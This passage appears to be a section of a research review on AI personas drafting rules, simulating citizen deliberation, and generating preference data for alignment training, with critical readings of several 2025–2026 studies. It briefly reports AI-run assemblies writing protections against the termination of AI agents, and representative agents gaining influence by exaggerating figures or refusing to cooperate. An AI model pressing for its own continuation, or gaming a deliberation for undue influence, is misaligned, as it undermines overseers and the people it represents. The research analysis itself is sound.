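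## Personas that draft rules, alone and in groups

No published study appears to have compared a constitution written by personas with one written by the people those personas represent. The nearest comparison, by Bell and colleagues, used two constitutions that both came from human records. But several experiments have had models write or negotiate rules while playing various people, and some have compared the process with a real public.

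### Writing from a group label

An early attempt was a 2023 online forum post responding to OpenAI's request for proposals on how the public could steer AI. It tested a crowdsourced constitution with groups in place of individual voters. GPT listed dozens of demographic, political and philosophical groups and selected five as the most common: Millennials, women, conservatives, liberals and environmentalists. It wrote a constitution from each group's perspective, then simulated debates in which pairs of groups merged their texts.

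Each constitution contains little beyond what its group's label suggests. The women's constitution covers gender equality, sexism and uplifting the marginalised; the conservatives' covers tradition, limited government and free markets; and the Millennials' covers technology and sustainability. None of the five includes a principle that the model should be accurate, although nearly half of the PRISM participants requested truthfulness. The constitutions don't represent a woman who mainly wants correct answers about her tax return, or a Millennial who dislikes new technology. The groups also overlap, so three of the five constitutions would be meant to represent a liberal Millennial woman.

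The debates then removed much of what was distinctive. The conservative persona asked for the rule of law and limited government. The liberal persona accepted the rule of law, but their joint text dropped limited government and free markets. The next merger, with the joint text of Millennials and women, dropped the rule of law. Only a line about balancing traditional values with progressive change remained of the conservative position, though no persona had argued against the parts that were dropped. According to the proposal, the model did little beyond combining ideas, and the groups were meant only as placeholders for individual voters.

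A model can draft better rules for a persona if it starts from something written by a person who holds the persona's views, rather than from a label alone. *EigenBench* (2025), which tests how well models' behaviour fits a given set of values, had models turn ten principles by the conservative philosopher Russell Kirk into a constitution. Readers can check such a constitution against its source. But Kirk was one thinker, and his list cannot show how many conservatives today would want a chatbot to follow it.

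Personas can also be invented for each case. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), a model created six personas for every medical dilemma, each with a core value, an ethical framework, a duty, an emotion and a role. One is a "Public Health Steward" who follows utilitarianism. Each persona commented on the dilemma, and the main model summarised the comments. With Qwen2.5-7B, the summaries covered 44% of the values that the benchmark lists, up from 32% without personas. But personas reduced coverage from 39% to 30% with Gemma-7B and from 27% to 21% with ChatGPT. These are old models, and we can't tell from the scores whether the personas never raised the missing values or the summaries dropped them. Still, even in the best case, the summaries left out more than half of the listed values, although the six personas were designed to differ.

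### One model playing an assembly

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) staged 40 constitutional assemblies with the same cast: an Idealist, a Pragmatist, a Libertarian, a Communitarian, a Global Digital Rights Expert and a neutral Secretary. Half of the assemblies also had a "Hegemon" assigned to oppose the others. One model played every persona in a session, and the sessions covered six model families. The assemblies wrote constitutions for a community of AI agents, so there is no human population to compare them with. But because the cast stayed the same, the experiment shows how much the result depends on the model behind the personas.

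The content of these constitutions depends a great deal on the model. All the texts shared a core of provisions, such as protection from arbitrary termination and a right to fair procedures, but half of the Z-AI model's clauses concerned cognitive autonomy and expression, compared with 12% of GPT-OSS's. The Libertarian persona voted against 37% of provisions when run on Gemini, 3% on Mistral and none on Elephant Alpha. A reader might attribute a constitution's emphasis to the personas' five political outlooks when much of it came from the choice of model.

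The Hegemon's behavior also varied by model. It voted against 94% of provisions in Z-AI's sessions but for every provision in Mistral's and Elephant Alpha's. In those two models' sessions, it made cooperative proposals from the start, so it did not simply give in during the debate. Even when the Hegemon was hostile, the constitutions' themes were statistically indistinguishable from those of assemblies without one. Under majority rule, a lone dissenter could not defeat a provision. Including an unpopular view in a persona panel therefore does not ensure that it affects the text.

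The Digital Rights Expert supplied 36% of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to a persona, compared with about 15% for most of the others. They attribute this to the software, which loaded the personas in alphabetical order of file name, so the expert always spoke first. That is plausible, but because the order never changed, the study can't show whether the expert contributed more because it spoke first or because it was the only expert on the subject.

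Many of the clauses use legal language without specifying what it requires. Of the 86 clauses about ending an agent's existence, only 18 identify who may do it, and 27 call for due process or something similar but don't name anyone to provide it. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that the models can assist human lawmakers but not replace them.

Approval by personas adds little reassurance about a constitution. In *Can AI Learn Its Own Rules?*, a blog post that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, 13 simulated evaluators criticised a constitution over six rounds. In the early rounds, a safety researcher kept asking for more warnings and a helpfulness advocate for fewer, and satisfaction fell from 62% to 46%. It reached 85% after new instructions told the evaluators to rate whether the evidence persuaded them rather than whether they were happy with the text. The constitution had also changed,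 and no people checked the ratings, so the 85% is very weak evidence of the constitution's quality. The exercise does show how easily a designer can redefine a conflict of values as a shortage of evidence when the evaluators are simulated, since real evaluators could have refused to answer the new question.

### Agreement at the earliest opportunity

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of negotiations between "pluralistic agents", AI agents that each represent one person. To develop the system, they used personas with invented backstories in place of people. Each deliberation had four stages.

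1. An agent interviews the persona it will represent about the policy topic.
2. The agents discuss the topic under aliases, with one message each per round.
3. A separate model, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy after each round and revises it in response to the next round of arguments.
4. The personas judge whether the final policy satisfies them.

In the first experiment, agents wrote policies on AI swarms, large groups of AI agents that act together. Their proposed rules included human approval for high-stakes actions and protections, modelled on whistleblower laws, for agents that report misconduct by other agents. The personas were easily satisfied, and all 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest permitted round because the agents already agreed.

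The researchers matched the personas' demographics to the US population, but it is hard to believe that 1,000 groups of real Americans would all agree on a policy so quickly. The open wording probably contributed, because a policy that nobody has to pay for can include something for everyone. Huang and colleagues found that real people also readily accepted general statements when Americans voted on rules for a chatbot. Without human groups doing the same task, the experiment cannot show how much of the agreement came from the models.

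Anthis and colleagues therefore gave the agents a fixed budget to divide among four priorities. For privacy, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. The researchers scored how close the group's budget came to the one each persona had wanted by subtracting the total variation distance between the two from 100.

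A persona that wanted a 40/30/20/10 split and got 25/25/25/25 would score 80. A persona with average views will score high even if its agent had little influence, so one persona's score is not a measure of its agent's influence. But the researchers randomly varied how the agents behaved, so differences in average scores do show which behaviours gave agents influence.

Across 5,947 deliberations, personas got a budget closer to their own if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, gave exact figures or spoke later in the round. Exaggerating the figures also helped, but less than stating them accurately. It made no significant difference whether an agent relied on logic or on personal stories. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the other four models, and those based on Mistral Large had less. With so many deliberations, even small effects are statistically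 significant, so these results are better evidence of the direction of each effect than of its practical importance.

A view can thus gain weight for reasons unrelated to how many people hold it. The designer of a panel of invented personas controls these settings and could shift the outcome by accident, for instance by allowing some agents longer messages. If real people instructed the agents, those who knew which instructions work, or could afford a more persuasive model, would have an advantage. Speaking order may also affect systems differently, since the first speaker contributed most in Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies, while later speakers did better here.

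### The Shin-Kori comparison

In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed them before they received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after three days of deliberation. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* repeats this process with grounded personas. For each of six models, the researchers built 498 personas from the first survey, using each respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party but not their opinion on the reactors. The personas answered the question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in groups of six for three rounds.

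| Share in favour of resuming, among those who took a side | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Personas, lowest to highest of six models | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but with every model, most personas that took a side ended up favouring a halt. The information slightly increased support for resuming among the citizens, but in five of the six models it reduced support among the personas, by up to 28 points. The personas differed from the panel even though all six models gave the panel's real recommendation when asked directly.

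Hearing from other agents had surprisingly little effect on the outcome. In a control condition, each agent spoke three times but saw only its own earlier statements, and the final shares were within 9 points of those from the full discussion. A separate experiment on other Korean policy questions compared groups that started out all on one side, all on the other, or evenly split. On six of the seven questions, all three kinds of group reached nearly the same final positions. If that also holds for discussions about AI behaviour, choosing a representative panel of personas would do little to make the result representative, because the discussion would largely erase the differences between panels.

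The agents also responded strangely to the supposed source of an argument. The researchers showed each agent the same argument against its current position but varied the stated source. In all six models, fewer agents changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no stated source. When it was attributed to the agent's own previous statement, 81 to 93% changed sides. Telling the agents how their real counterparts had first answered brought the final results closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents stuck to the side they had been given.

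The simulated discussion was much simpler than the real session, which had expert presentations, moderators and time for questions. The profiles contained only five facts about each person, and the researchers could not use the published data to follow individual citizens through the later surveys. The comparison therefore tests only this simulation. But the sealed monologues show that apparent persuasion may be a model drifting towards its default answer, a problem that more realistic profiles might not fix.

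### Personas built from assembly members' answers

Perhaps deliberating agents fail because they start out too similar. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) tests this with material from human citizens' assemblies on 12 topics, including climate policy, health care and urban planning. In the main study, groups of five agents discussed these topics using 11 combinations of models and settings. Its 1,980 runs included 660 baselines without discussion. The agents' discussions averaged 2.94 on an automated quality scale from 0 to 4, close to the 2.98 for a human deliberation. But before discussion, the agents' survey answers were on average only about a third as far apart as people's (6.5 against 18.8).

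Flechtner judges the result of a discussion by the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate statements about a topic, called considerations, and rank several policies. For every pair of participants, the index compares how strongly their ratings correlate with how strongly their rankings do:

DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |correlation of ratings − correlation of rankings|

If every pair's ratings correlated at 0.8 and their rankings at 0.4, the index would be 0.2. It would rise to 0.8 if the rankings correlated at 0.7 instead. A group can score highly without agreeing on a policy, as long as people who weigh the issues differently also want different policies. The index rose by about 0.10 on average in the human assemblies but by only 0.03 among agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate.

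In a pilot, Flechtner replaced the identical agents with personas built from real answers. Software sorted each assembly's members into five clusters by their ratings. A model wrote a profile of each cluster's opinions, without demographic details, and every group of five agents had one persona from each cluster. Across 60 deliberations, this raised the average distance between agents from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. Personas based on real answers can therefore eliminate uniformity at the start of a discussion.

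The personas' discussion did not work as it does among people. The index fell by 0.06, which is not a statistically significant change. The personas came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, while people came to agree more about both, especially the policies. Flechtner infers that the models adjust their values to fit their policy preferences. That goes further than the data, which show where agreement increased but not why. The pilot also covered only three topics and two models.

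The new diversity wasn't representative either. On one topic, energy, the clusters contained 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 of the 29 participants, yet each got one of the five seats, so a single person's view had a fifth of the votes. The profiles probably exaggerated differences too, because the model wrote each one from the five considerations on which the cluster was furthest from the average, and was told that the persona rates these "very high" or "very low". Larger groups with seats in proportion to cluster size would correct the unequal representation but not the exaggeration.

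### Personas for people who are absent

Personas can also contribute to a discussion in which people make the decisions. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried this at a three-day assembly on campus sustainability with 19 undergraduate volunteers, most of whom already cared about the subject. The researchers got the idea of having a model play assigned characters after students at an earlier assembly struggled to do it themselves.

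The tool transcribed each group's conversation and invented three people, often local business owners or facilities staff, whom the university's decisions might affect but whose concerns the students had overlooked. The students chose one, read that person's objections and discussed whether to take them into account. They could also ask the tool to write a question for a panel of experts from that person's point of view.

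The students agreed strongly that the tool had started discussion about missing perspectives, averaging 6.16 on what appears to be a seven-point scale. They rated the generated questions lower (5.42), and some found them too general or too similar to their own. Still, two groups recommended questions about the effects on small businesses to the panel. One student warned that the tool might become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

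An inaccurate persona does less harm in this role than it would as a voter. The students could reject what it said, and an argument about the cost of insulation can be sound even if no shop owner made it. Fulay and Roy did not ask local business owners whether the personas had raised the owners' main concerns, so the tool may have drawn attention to the wrong ones. The Shin-Kori researchers suggest using simulated deliberation in a similar way, to produce arguments for people to examine, but note that they had no benchmark for testing whether these arguments match the public's.

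### Agents that represent real people

Anthis and colleagues also tested their system with 746 Americans, recruited online with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant helped set an AI safety budget in three ways, in random order and on randomly chosen topics. All the researchers are affiliated with Google DeepMind, which could use such a system itself.

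- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people.
- With an agent representative, the participant gave an interview and the agent then spoke for them in the discussion.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself, also taking account of four mock interviews with personas.

Average final satisfaction, on a ten-point scale, was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agent representative and 6.1 for the single AI. The table shows how much higher the first two scored than the single AI, in standardised units.

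| Measure | Direct discussion | Agent representative |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, final comparison of all three | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Satisfaction, ratings during each process | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the fairness gap. The 68% matches the questionnaire result, the most favourable of the three satisfaction measures. The final comparison gives 58%, and the ratings during each process give 40%. The fairness result is stronger, since participants rated representation by an agent about as fair as direct discussion, with no significant difference.

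An important limitation of the experiment is that no participant deliberated with another person. In direct discussion, each participant was the only human among four AI agents, and some had trouble keeping up. Participants were evenly divided when asked to compare an agent representative with a discussion among humans, but they had to imagine the human discussion. The study therefore supports the claim that people find representation by an agent reasonably fair, but doesn't show that agents would reach the same decisions as the people they represent.

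Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, but these judgements explained almost none of their preference for direct discussion, so they seem to have valued taking part for some other reason. One wrote that they "had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". People can also reconsider their views during a debate they take part in, while an agent has only the interview to go on. Participants changed their own budgets slightly more after direct discussion, by 15.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 after an agent spoke for them.

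People with less cooperative agents leaned more towards representation over direct discussion. Many users might therefore choose a stubborn agent if they could, and the experiment with personas suggests that this would often work. Such choices could make compromise harder for everyone. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate the system to gain undue influence.

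### Consent and accountability

Even an accurate persona has no authority to speak for anyone. Suppose a panel includes Denise, the invented bus driver, and her agent trades the rule about medical privacy for one about clear language. No real person in her position agreed to the trade, and nobody can object on her behalf or hold her accountable for it. The developers could still describe the result as a compromise that older working-class people had accepted.

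Several researchers who build or test such systems reject using them to replace real people. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) present a public tool for reading AI legislation from viewpoints such as "Civilian" and "Policymaker". They state that model-generated perspectives cannot speak for the communities they name, and offer theirs only as ways to analyse a text. The Shin-Kori researchers also argue against substituting simulated participants for the public in policy decisions. In 2023, researchers who tried Claude on Polis consultations accepted vote prediction as a way to amplify participants' voices, but rejected it as a replacement for participants, for both ethical and practical reasons.

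The ethical objection would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. If the simulated Shin-Kori panel had matched the real one exactly, it would have predicted what citizens would decide. But using it in place of the real panel would still have kept citizens from making the decision themselves, and from hearing the arguments, demanding better information or changing the question.

Anthis and colleagues defend a different practice, in which an agent acts for a real person who has told it what they want. People have little time for policy, and specialists currently write much of AI safety policy in relative isolation. An agent could attend far more discussions than its owner. It could also join discussions that require long training or depend on information that a company or government cannot share widely. Without an agent, most people would realistically have no say in these discussions.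 The researchers recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

This defence does not cover invented personas. A real bus driver who instructs an agent has chosen to take part, and a well-designed system would let her read what it said, correct it or withdraw. An invented persona has nobody behind it to do this, so a panel of a thousand such personas adds no participants. Grounded personas are a less obvious case. The Shin-Kori personas came from the records of real people who had answered a survey but had not asked anyone to argue for them in a new debate. A persona with detailed records might predict someone's views better than an agent based on a hurried interview, but it would still lack that person's permission.

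Flechtner's main concern is how people treat a model's output. The output is a tool if people use it to support their own reasoning and still judge for themselves what counts as a good argument. Summaries, translations and prompts for reflection can all be tools in this sense. Flechtner objects when a group treats the output as reasoning with independent weight, whether it comes from a simulation or a digital representative of a citizen. The evidence is less direct for representatives, because the personas in the pilot came from clusters of survey answers and no real person had instructed them.

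Instructing an agent only at the start may also not be enough to make it accountable. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants gave a short interview, and their agents then argued for them. On confidential subjects, participants might not even be able to read the discussion, so they could not tell whether their agent had followed their instructions or given up something they cared about. The case for agents is strongest where ordinary participation is impossible, but people would also find it hardest to check their agents there.

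## Training on persona data, survey data and human ratings

Differences between personas and people matter to users only if they change the trained model, and training can exaggerate or erase those differences. The model trained on the American public constitution had lower bias scores than its counterpart, but that comparison did not isolate the effect of who wrote the principles. Other experiments vary the source of the training data more directly, using invented personas, survey records or people's ratings.

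### From a survey answer to a training example

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned survey answers into preference data. They used the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries with nationally representative samples. They kept 41 of its 59 groups of related questions, those about how people should behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

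One of these respondents is a Brazilian woman in her fifties who left school after lower secondary education. In the first stage, a language model received her demographics, a group of survey questions and her answers. It wrote a question she might ask an AI assistant and two short answers, one that fits her views and one that contradicts them. In her question, coworkers at a factory plan an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month, and she is afraid of losing her job. The preferred answer advises her not to join, and the other advises her to join. The paper does not print her survey answer, but the example implies that she rejected unofficial strikes.

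In the second stage, a model expanded each short answer into a full reply without changing its position. The preferred reply warns that she could be fired, recommends official complaints and mentions the stress of confrontation. The other argues that management cannot fire everyone. The pipeline produced five such examples per respondent for each group of questions.

Only the direction of the advice comes from the woman. The model invented the factory, the accidents and the reasons. She might oppose unofficial strikes because they are illegal or because she distrusts the organisers, and she might make an exception after two accidents. The preferred reply mentions "the position you've shared", although the user in the example hasn't shared one. This is probably because the second-stage prompt gave the model a position to defend.

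In another published example, the model made an Indian man over 60 a rice farmer in his family's village, although the record printed with the example lists him as living in a city of 100,000 to 500,000 people. Grounding a persona in a real answer doesn't prevent a model from adding doubtful details.

The method also assumes that people want an assistant to argue for their own views. Agarwal and colleagues told the model to take sides and not to sound neutral. But many PRISM participants objected to AI systems that influence users' opinions. The Brazilian woman, for example, might refuse to strike but still want an assistant to explain both options.

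(The paper gives the size of the dataset as roughly 500,000 examples. By its own description, 2,000 respondents with 41 question groups and five examples each would produce 410,000.)

### Checks on the generated data

The researchers first tested whether the values of different countries were still distinguishable after the conversion. They took 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe and trained a simple classifier to guess each person's country. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right for 89.4% of people when it used their survey answers and for 78.0% when it used the generated data. For the generated data, the researchers converted the replies into numerical vectors and subtracted each rejected reply's vector from that of the preferred reply. This should remove local details that both replies mention, but not those that appear in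 only one, so the 78.0% may reflect such details as well as values.

They also measured how far apart respondents from the same country were, scaling the distances to average 1 in each dataset. The real and generated distances had similar distributions, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.051, so the model did not turn everyone in a country into one typical citizen. This shows that the generated respondents differ by about the right amount, but it doesn't show that each one differs from the others in the right way. The check would give the same result if the pipeline had swapped two Brazilians' values, and random variation in a model's writing also increases the distances between people.

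In a more direct check, the researchers read 50 examples and judged that 98% followed the respondent's survey answers. They also found a few cultural mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

### What country-specific training changed

Agarwal and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate preference model. DPO uses the same formula as a preference model to predict which answer people prefer, but it calculates each answer's score from the model being trained:

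score = β × log(probability of the answer now / probability before training)

Here β is a constant that sets how strongly a change in probability affects an answer's score. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other answer's.

The main test used GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies that scores cultures on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and planning for the future. Each trained model answered 900 everyday dilemmas, and another model scored its answers from 1 to 7. The error is the average gap between the model's nine scores and the country's GLOBE scores. Training on PLURAL reduced this error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of those reductions was statistically significant.

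These reductions are real but mostly not specific to a country. The GLOBE profiles of the five countries are 0.494 points apart on average, while the five trained models are 0.089 points apart, about 18% as much. The Indian model was still 0.943 points from India's profile, nearly twice the average distance between two of the countries.

These figures let us estimate how much the respondents' nationality mattered. Suppose the Indian model is about as far from the other four as the average pair. A model trained on another country's respondents would then typically miss India's profile by at most 0.943 + 0.089, or about 1.03 points, compared with 1.304 for the untrained model. So at least three quarters of the improvement for India would probably have occurred with Brazilian or Japanese data. This shared improvement may come from values that all five countries hold more strongly than the untrained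 model does, or simply from training on answers that take a side.

The training method partly explains this. Models trained to imitate the preferred answers, rather than with DPO, kept 23% of the variation between countries after one pass through the data and 30% after two. PLURAL therefore contains more information about national differences than the DPO models learned.

### Survey respondents against invented personas

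To test whether real survey answers were necessary, Agarwal and colleagues generated Indian training data from PersonaHub, the large collection of invented personas, using the same two stages and writing models. Because PersonaHub has only about 1,300 personas related to India, they also trained a model on an equally sized random subset of PLURAL's Indian data.

| Training data for India | Average error | Reduction |
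|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| PersonaHub, about 5,000 examples | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| PLURAL, 5,000 examples | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| PLURAL, all 18,096 examples | 0.943 | 27.7% |

The full PLURAL dataset beat PersonaHub by 20.7 percentage points. When the datasets were the same size, the lead was about 11 points, and the other 10 or so came from PLURAL's additional examples. Comparing PersonaHub with the full dataset would make the benefit of grounding look almost twice as large as it was.

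Even the 11 points may not all come from real answers. For PLURAL, the writing model also received the survey's questions about values. For PersonaHub, it apparently received only a persona, so the PersonaHub examples may have been about values less often. A fairer test would put the same 41 groups of questions to the invented personas and build training data from their answers. The researchers also selected personas whose descriptions contained the string "india". A literal search would match "Indiana" too, and the paper doesn't mention removing those personas.

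The result is still some evidence for grounding, and it agrees with *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), which concludes that personas help most when they contain evidence of real behaviour and represent the target population. But the result comes from one country and one base model, and Brazilian data might have done nearly as well as Indian data on the same test.

### What the human evaluators judged

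The 176 human evaluators lived in India, Brazil and Japan. For each of ten dilemmas, they chose which of two answers was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. In one comparison between the PLURAL model and the untrained model, 104 evaluators chose the PLURAL model's answer 66% of the time. They chose it 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not significantly better than chance.

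This question is about how residents see their own country, and people can answer it correctly without wanting an AI system to behave that way. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. Evaluators also said which answer matched their own values, but the paper doesn't report those results because the researchers considered the sample too small to estimate a population's values.

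The 68 Indian evaluators were mostly young and male (52 were under 30 and 53 were men), and their idea of a typical Indian may itself be a stereotype. The researchers used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so people would probably notice a difference less than 66% of the time across the whole benchmark.

A faithful dataset also contains views that many developers would refuse to teach a model. If a respondent said that bribery could be justified or that men had more right to a job than women, the pipeline generated arguments for that position. But training barely changed the models' scores on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the base model's safety training may have limited the change. Whether a developer should try to overcome that effect is a moral question that more accurate survey data would not settle.

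### Candidate answers that hide preferences

Human annotators can express a preference only if one of the answers they see reflects it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues investigated how often that happens. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and picked one of four answers to each. Two answers represented opposite values, one was balanced and one was a model's default answer.

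The analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. In all five countries, people's average scores were spread widely around the middle of both dimensions. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their average scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people had scores within the models' range.

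Chance explains some of the spread among participants. Each participant saw only about seven requests per dimension (if the two dimensions had equal numbers), and someone who picked at random among the two opposing answers and the balanced one would typically score about 0.15 from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. The models' one-sidedness is harder to dismiss, although the models wrote their own answers while people chose from a list.

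Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." A religious user might want comfort that draws on their faith. If all four candidate answers are secular, the user picks the kindest one, and the dataset records a preference for kindness but nothing about religion. Asking more religious users would not fix this, because they would be choosing from the same secular answers.

Developers usually generate candidate answers by sampling a model several times independently. On average, four such answers included a traditional one for only 15% of requests and one with survival values for 30%. If each answer has the same independent chance p of being traditional, the chance of getting at least one among n answers is:

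P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With four answers, a result of 15% implies that p is about 4%. Annotators would have to read 23 answers per request to see a traditional one 60% of the time.

Negatively correlated sampling can produce a varied set with only four answers. A developer asks one model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values", so that having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. With this prompt, 60% of sets included a traditional answer and 53% included one with survival values, although the prompt named neither dimension. Writing the answers in one text lets the model make each one different from the others, though it can also make a simulated person's beliefs too consistent when the answers all come from that person.

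Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn from these answers. For each PRISM prompt, a GPT-4o judge chose the answer closer to one value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled answers expressed the target value little more often than before, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When models were fine-tuned on negatively correlated answers, the judge preferred them to the originals in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. Because no people made the choices, the experiment shows what a model could learn from a consistent annotator but doesn't measure what real annotators want.

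This problem also affects simulated annotators. Even a persona that perfectly matched a religious user could not teach a model anything about religion by choosing between two secular answers. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how training changes models' values, found that preference data often changed those values very little, possibly for the same reason.

The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same answers. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. A model wrote the answers. The annotators were not a national sample like the 15,000 survey participants, but the researchers provide subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

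### Whose ratings, and how to combine them

Once the candidate answers vary enough, the choice of annotators might change the model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, using 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The prompts were about gender, and each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. People who rated the same answer gave it different scores in 85.3% of cases.

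Some disagreement followed demographic lines. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. (These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds, not points on the rating scale.)

The researchers then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 3.5 percentage points lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness was 4.9 points higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 4.6 points higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'.

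The source of the ratings therefore had a measurable effect, but the scores don't show which model served its own group better, because they came from GPT-4o-mini. If its ratings of emotional awareness are closer to those of White liberals, models trained on White liberals' ratings will score higher even if every group would be equally happy with its own model. A direct test would have each group rate the models without knowing which one was trained on its ratings.

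The way the researchers combined ratings had a larger effect. They trained models on the toxicity ratings in five ways and compared them with untrained models:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Use the average rating | −0.229 |
| Use the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

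Keeping every rating instead of only the majority rating lowered toxicity by a further 8.4 points, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. A five-point rating scale also worked better than a yes-or-no scale (−0.242 compared with −0.198).

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority views, but their results only partly support this. The methods differ in how much data they use. Keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many examples as keeping one per answer, and requiring full agreement discards most of the answers. Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both produce one rating per answer, and averaging performed clearly better. But an average also hides who disagreed, and it may have worked because it reflects how strongly people felt, which a majority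 vote ignores. Lower toxicity is also not the same as better representation, since men saw less toxicity in the original answers than women did.

### Restoring variety with thirty people

A developer who wants more realistic personas could also train the simulator itself on data from a few real people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, using an experiment whose data had not been published, so the model could not have seen the results. 929 Americans played robbers choosing between two beaches. After an announcement about new security, they estimated the chances that the security protected the first beach, the second or both, then decided whether to rob one.

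Given only demographic descriptions, GPT-4.1 produced 19 distinct combinations of estimates across 929 simulated participants, while people produced 340. After fine-tuning on data from about 30 people in one of the eight versions of the experiment, it produced 374. The distance between the simulated and human distributions fell by at least half for every fine-tuned model.

Simulated participants with more variety did not necessarily behave like people. In the human data, 13 relationships between beliefs, conditions and decisions were statistically significant. The model with 374 combinations reproduced none of them with the right sign and significance. The best model, which learned from a quarter of the participants in four versions (about 115 people), reproduced 10. It also produced significant effects for a third of the relationships that were not significant in the human data.

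Choosing equal numbers of people from each ethnic group did not reliably improve the match for minorities, and the models always matched White participants best. A small balanced sample may therefore leave the worst-represented groups no better represented. The task, robbing imaginary beaches, is also very different from stating values, so the figure of 30 people is at most a hint of how many a persona panel would need.

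### Training on whole distributions

Instead of learning from individuals, a model can learn the share of people who give each answer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on about 70% of 1,506 questions from American opinion polls. The training minimised cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probabilities Q match the human shares P:

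loss = −Σ P(y) × log Q(y)

On questions the model had not seen, the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the untrained model's temperature, which made all its answers less certain in the same way, reduced the average to 0.17. More than half of the improvement may therefore come from correcting overconfidence rather than from learning what people think.

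Training on one topic improved the match on nearly all the others, but the gain depended on how closely the topics were related. For example, training on questions about COVID or politics helped most with questions about trust in institutions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports larger tests with four models. Compared with the best alternatives, fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32 to 46% on unseen topics and by 39 to 42% on a different family of surveys.

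Results across countries are less encouraging. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), training improved predictions for countries and questions the models had not seen. But the models still made systematic errors, especially on new questions, and their predictions remained less diverse than people's answers.

Free-text answers were much harder to predict. Jo also trained the model on short open-ended answers from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people to name, for example, something they read besides books. On new questions, the average total variation distance fell by only 7 percentage points, to 67%. For about a fifth of the questions, none of the model's answers matched a human one. Writing a principle is closer to this task than to picking an option in a poll.

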